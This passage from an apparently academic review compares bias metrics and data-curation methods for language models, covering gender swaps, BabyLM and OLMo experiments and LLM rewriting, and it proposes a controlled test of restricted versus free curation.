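Even tests built from the same stereotypes can give different results. *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) built two tests from 173 harmful claims that LGBTQ+ people had reported in a survey. One compared the probabilities a model gives to sentences that make such a claim about different groups, much as CrowS-Pairs does. In the other, the model judged whether a sentence like "James is queer" implies the claim. The highest $R^2$ between the two kinds of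 score was 0.328, so one explained at most a third of the variation in the other.

For one large BERT model, further training on news about the community improved the first score from 70.7 to 58.5, where 50 is ideal, but worsened the second from 63.2 to 79.5. A developer could report success or failure depending on which test they ran. Felkner and colleagues warn that the second kind of test is sensitive to wording, so it isn't necessarily more accurate than the first.

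The tests that Görge and colleagues chose have weaknesses. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* found that CrowS-Pairs scores were less closely related than some other measures to the bias that models showed when guessing people's professions from biographies. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Its ranking by BBQ accuracy was more like its rankings on reasoning tests than those on other bias tests. Görge and colleagues used BBQ's bias score, not its accuracy score, so this criticism applies to their results only indirectly.

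Questionnaires designed for people can be even more misleading. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), the models that behaved in the most sexist or racist ways in practical tasks tended to score lowest on tests of sexism and racism.

The weak results on the standard tests could therefore mean that curation changed little, or that it changed something these tests don't detect. A developer with a particular use in mind can avoid part of the problem by testing that use directly, for instance by having the model write job references for men and women with the same record.

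### Changing the text before the model learns from it

Fine-tuning starts with a model that already has biases. Training from scratch avoids this, but it usually takes too much computation to repeat for every version of a dataset. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, made it practical by training small models similar to BERT on about 100 million words, including children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. One run took about 30 GPU hours, compared with more than 500 for a standard BERT.

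In one experiment, researchers added a copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, with the gender reversed. This made the corpus 59% larger, so they also trained a control model on a corpus with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. Both models learned some grammar more slowly at first. The gender-balanced text clearly reduced bias, while the duplicated text reduced it only slightly. The effect was consistent across four random seeds.

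This is better evidence for balancing data than the Fraunhofer experiment, because the control rules out the extra text as the main cause. The swaps also went in both directions. But Trhlik and colleagues measured bias as the average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and their models were too limited for tests of realistic use.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) studied larger models in *Rewriting History* by changing the text partway through training. They took early saved versions of the open model OLMo 2, in its 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter sizes, and repeated a short stretch of training with altered documents. Their test used sentences like "The mechanic phoned the receptionist because he needed the address", in which the model has to say who "he" is. They picked professions for which the model did better when the pronoun matched the stereotype. They then used code to change the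 stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender in every document from that stretch that mentioned one of these professions.

The difference in accuracy between stereotypical and unstereotypical sentences shrank in both models, for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions. This supports the idea that one-sided swaps caused the overcorrection in the Fraunhofer models, because here each profession got swaps in the direction it needed. However, the researchers repeated only 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, so nobody knows whether the change would have lasted until the end of training. They also tested only sentences on which the model had already shown the bias.

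Later training can undo such gains. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared misaligned behaviour in models trained on unfiltered text and on text filtered to remove discussion of AI. The models differed at first, but the gap largely disappeared after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. The result may not hold for social bias, but a developer who tests only the raw model could overestimate the filter's effect.

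Removing harmful text can make later correction harder. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding text from the forum 4chan made raw models more toxic. But after the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on more toxic text were less toxic, up to a point. This is probably because toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes the model easier to steer away from it. If stereotypes work the same way, deleting them all would make models harder to correct, an effect the Fraunhofer tests can't show.

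### The missing comparison with unrestricted curation

The fine-tuning experiment doesn't test whether limiting a language model to narrow subtasks keeps its bias out of the data, because no version of the dataset was curated entirely by a language model. The mixed results of the model trained on the curated data don't show that the restriction failed, since data curated without it might have led to worse results. Even good results on every test wouldn't have shown that the restriction helped, because a language model curating without it might have produced equally good data.

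The experiment also tests the pipeline only as a whole. The gender data went through both the stereotype filter, which removed 13,452 sentences, and the swaps, which changed 80,279. No model was trained on data with only one of these changes, so how much each contributed is unknown.

The researchers also trained models on a version of the data that went through the same filter but got the simple swaps, which involve no language model. This is the closest thing to a test of the language model's role. The one person who checked the swaps had judged only 40% of the simple-swap decisions correct, compared with 77% for the controlled swaps. Even so, the models trained on the simple swaps did better in seven of the twelve comparisons on standard bias tests, and their HellaSwag scores were within 0.6 points of those for the controlled swaps. Handling grammar and facts more carefully had no clear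 benefit for the trained models.

On the job test, the simple swaps caused more overcorrection. Female words appeared in 85% of the 8B model's gendered completions for female-stereotyped jobs and 64% for male-stereotyped ones. But the simple-swap data had more than twice as many changed sentences and ended up with a female majority, so the difference can't be attributed to the language model's choices.

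Trhlik and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison. Classifiers had marked 3.39% of the sentences in their corpus as toxic or hateful. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote these sentences freely in one version of the corpus, with instructions to keep the meaning, and the researchers deleted them in another. Deletion reduced bias significantly, while rewriting reduced it surprisingly little. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences didn't reduce bias as much, so the smaller corpus doesn't explain the effect of deletion.

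The researchers suspect that Llama brought its own style and biases into the text. It is at least as plausible that the bias was already in the original text, since a rewrite that keeps the meaning of "Women are too bloody stupid to drive" repeats the stereotype in politer words. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and only the first would support restricting the model.

In the same study, a language model trained to swap references to gender and race, and otherwise leave the text alone, reduced bias more than rule-based gender swaps did and slightly improved performance. This result favours restricted rewriting, but the advantage may come from wider coverage, since the model also swapped references to race and changed 85% of the passages.

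*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) reports a contrary result. A classifier trained with examples that a language model had freely rewritten was more accurate overall than one trained with simple gender swaps, and its accuracy differed less between men and women. The rewrites offered more varied wording than swaps can. But the task was simple, with the classifier already reaching 96.7% before any rewriting, and the study compared free rewrites with mechanical swaps, not with rewrites from a language model given narrow instructions.

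A proper test would have the same language model curate the same corpus twice. The first time, it would get one broad instruction, such as to remove gender bias, and could delete or rewrite any text. The second time, it would answer only the pipeline's narrow questions. Researchers would have to match the amount of text removed and changed, because otherwise one version might do better only because it was edited more aggressively. They would then train models on both versions and on the unaltered text, with several random seeds, and compare the results separately for each group.

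Researchers could also repeat both versions with a different curating model. If the restriction keeps a model's own bias out, switching models should change the data from the narrow questions little and the freely edited data more. They could begin this part of the test by comparing the curated datasets directly, without any training.
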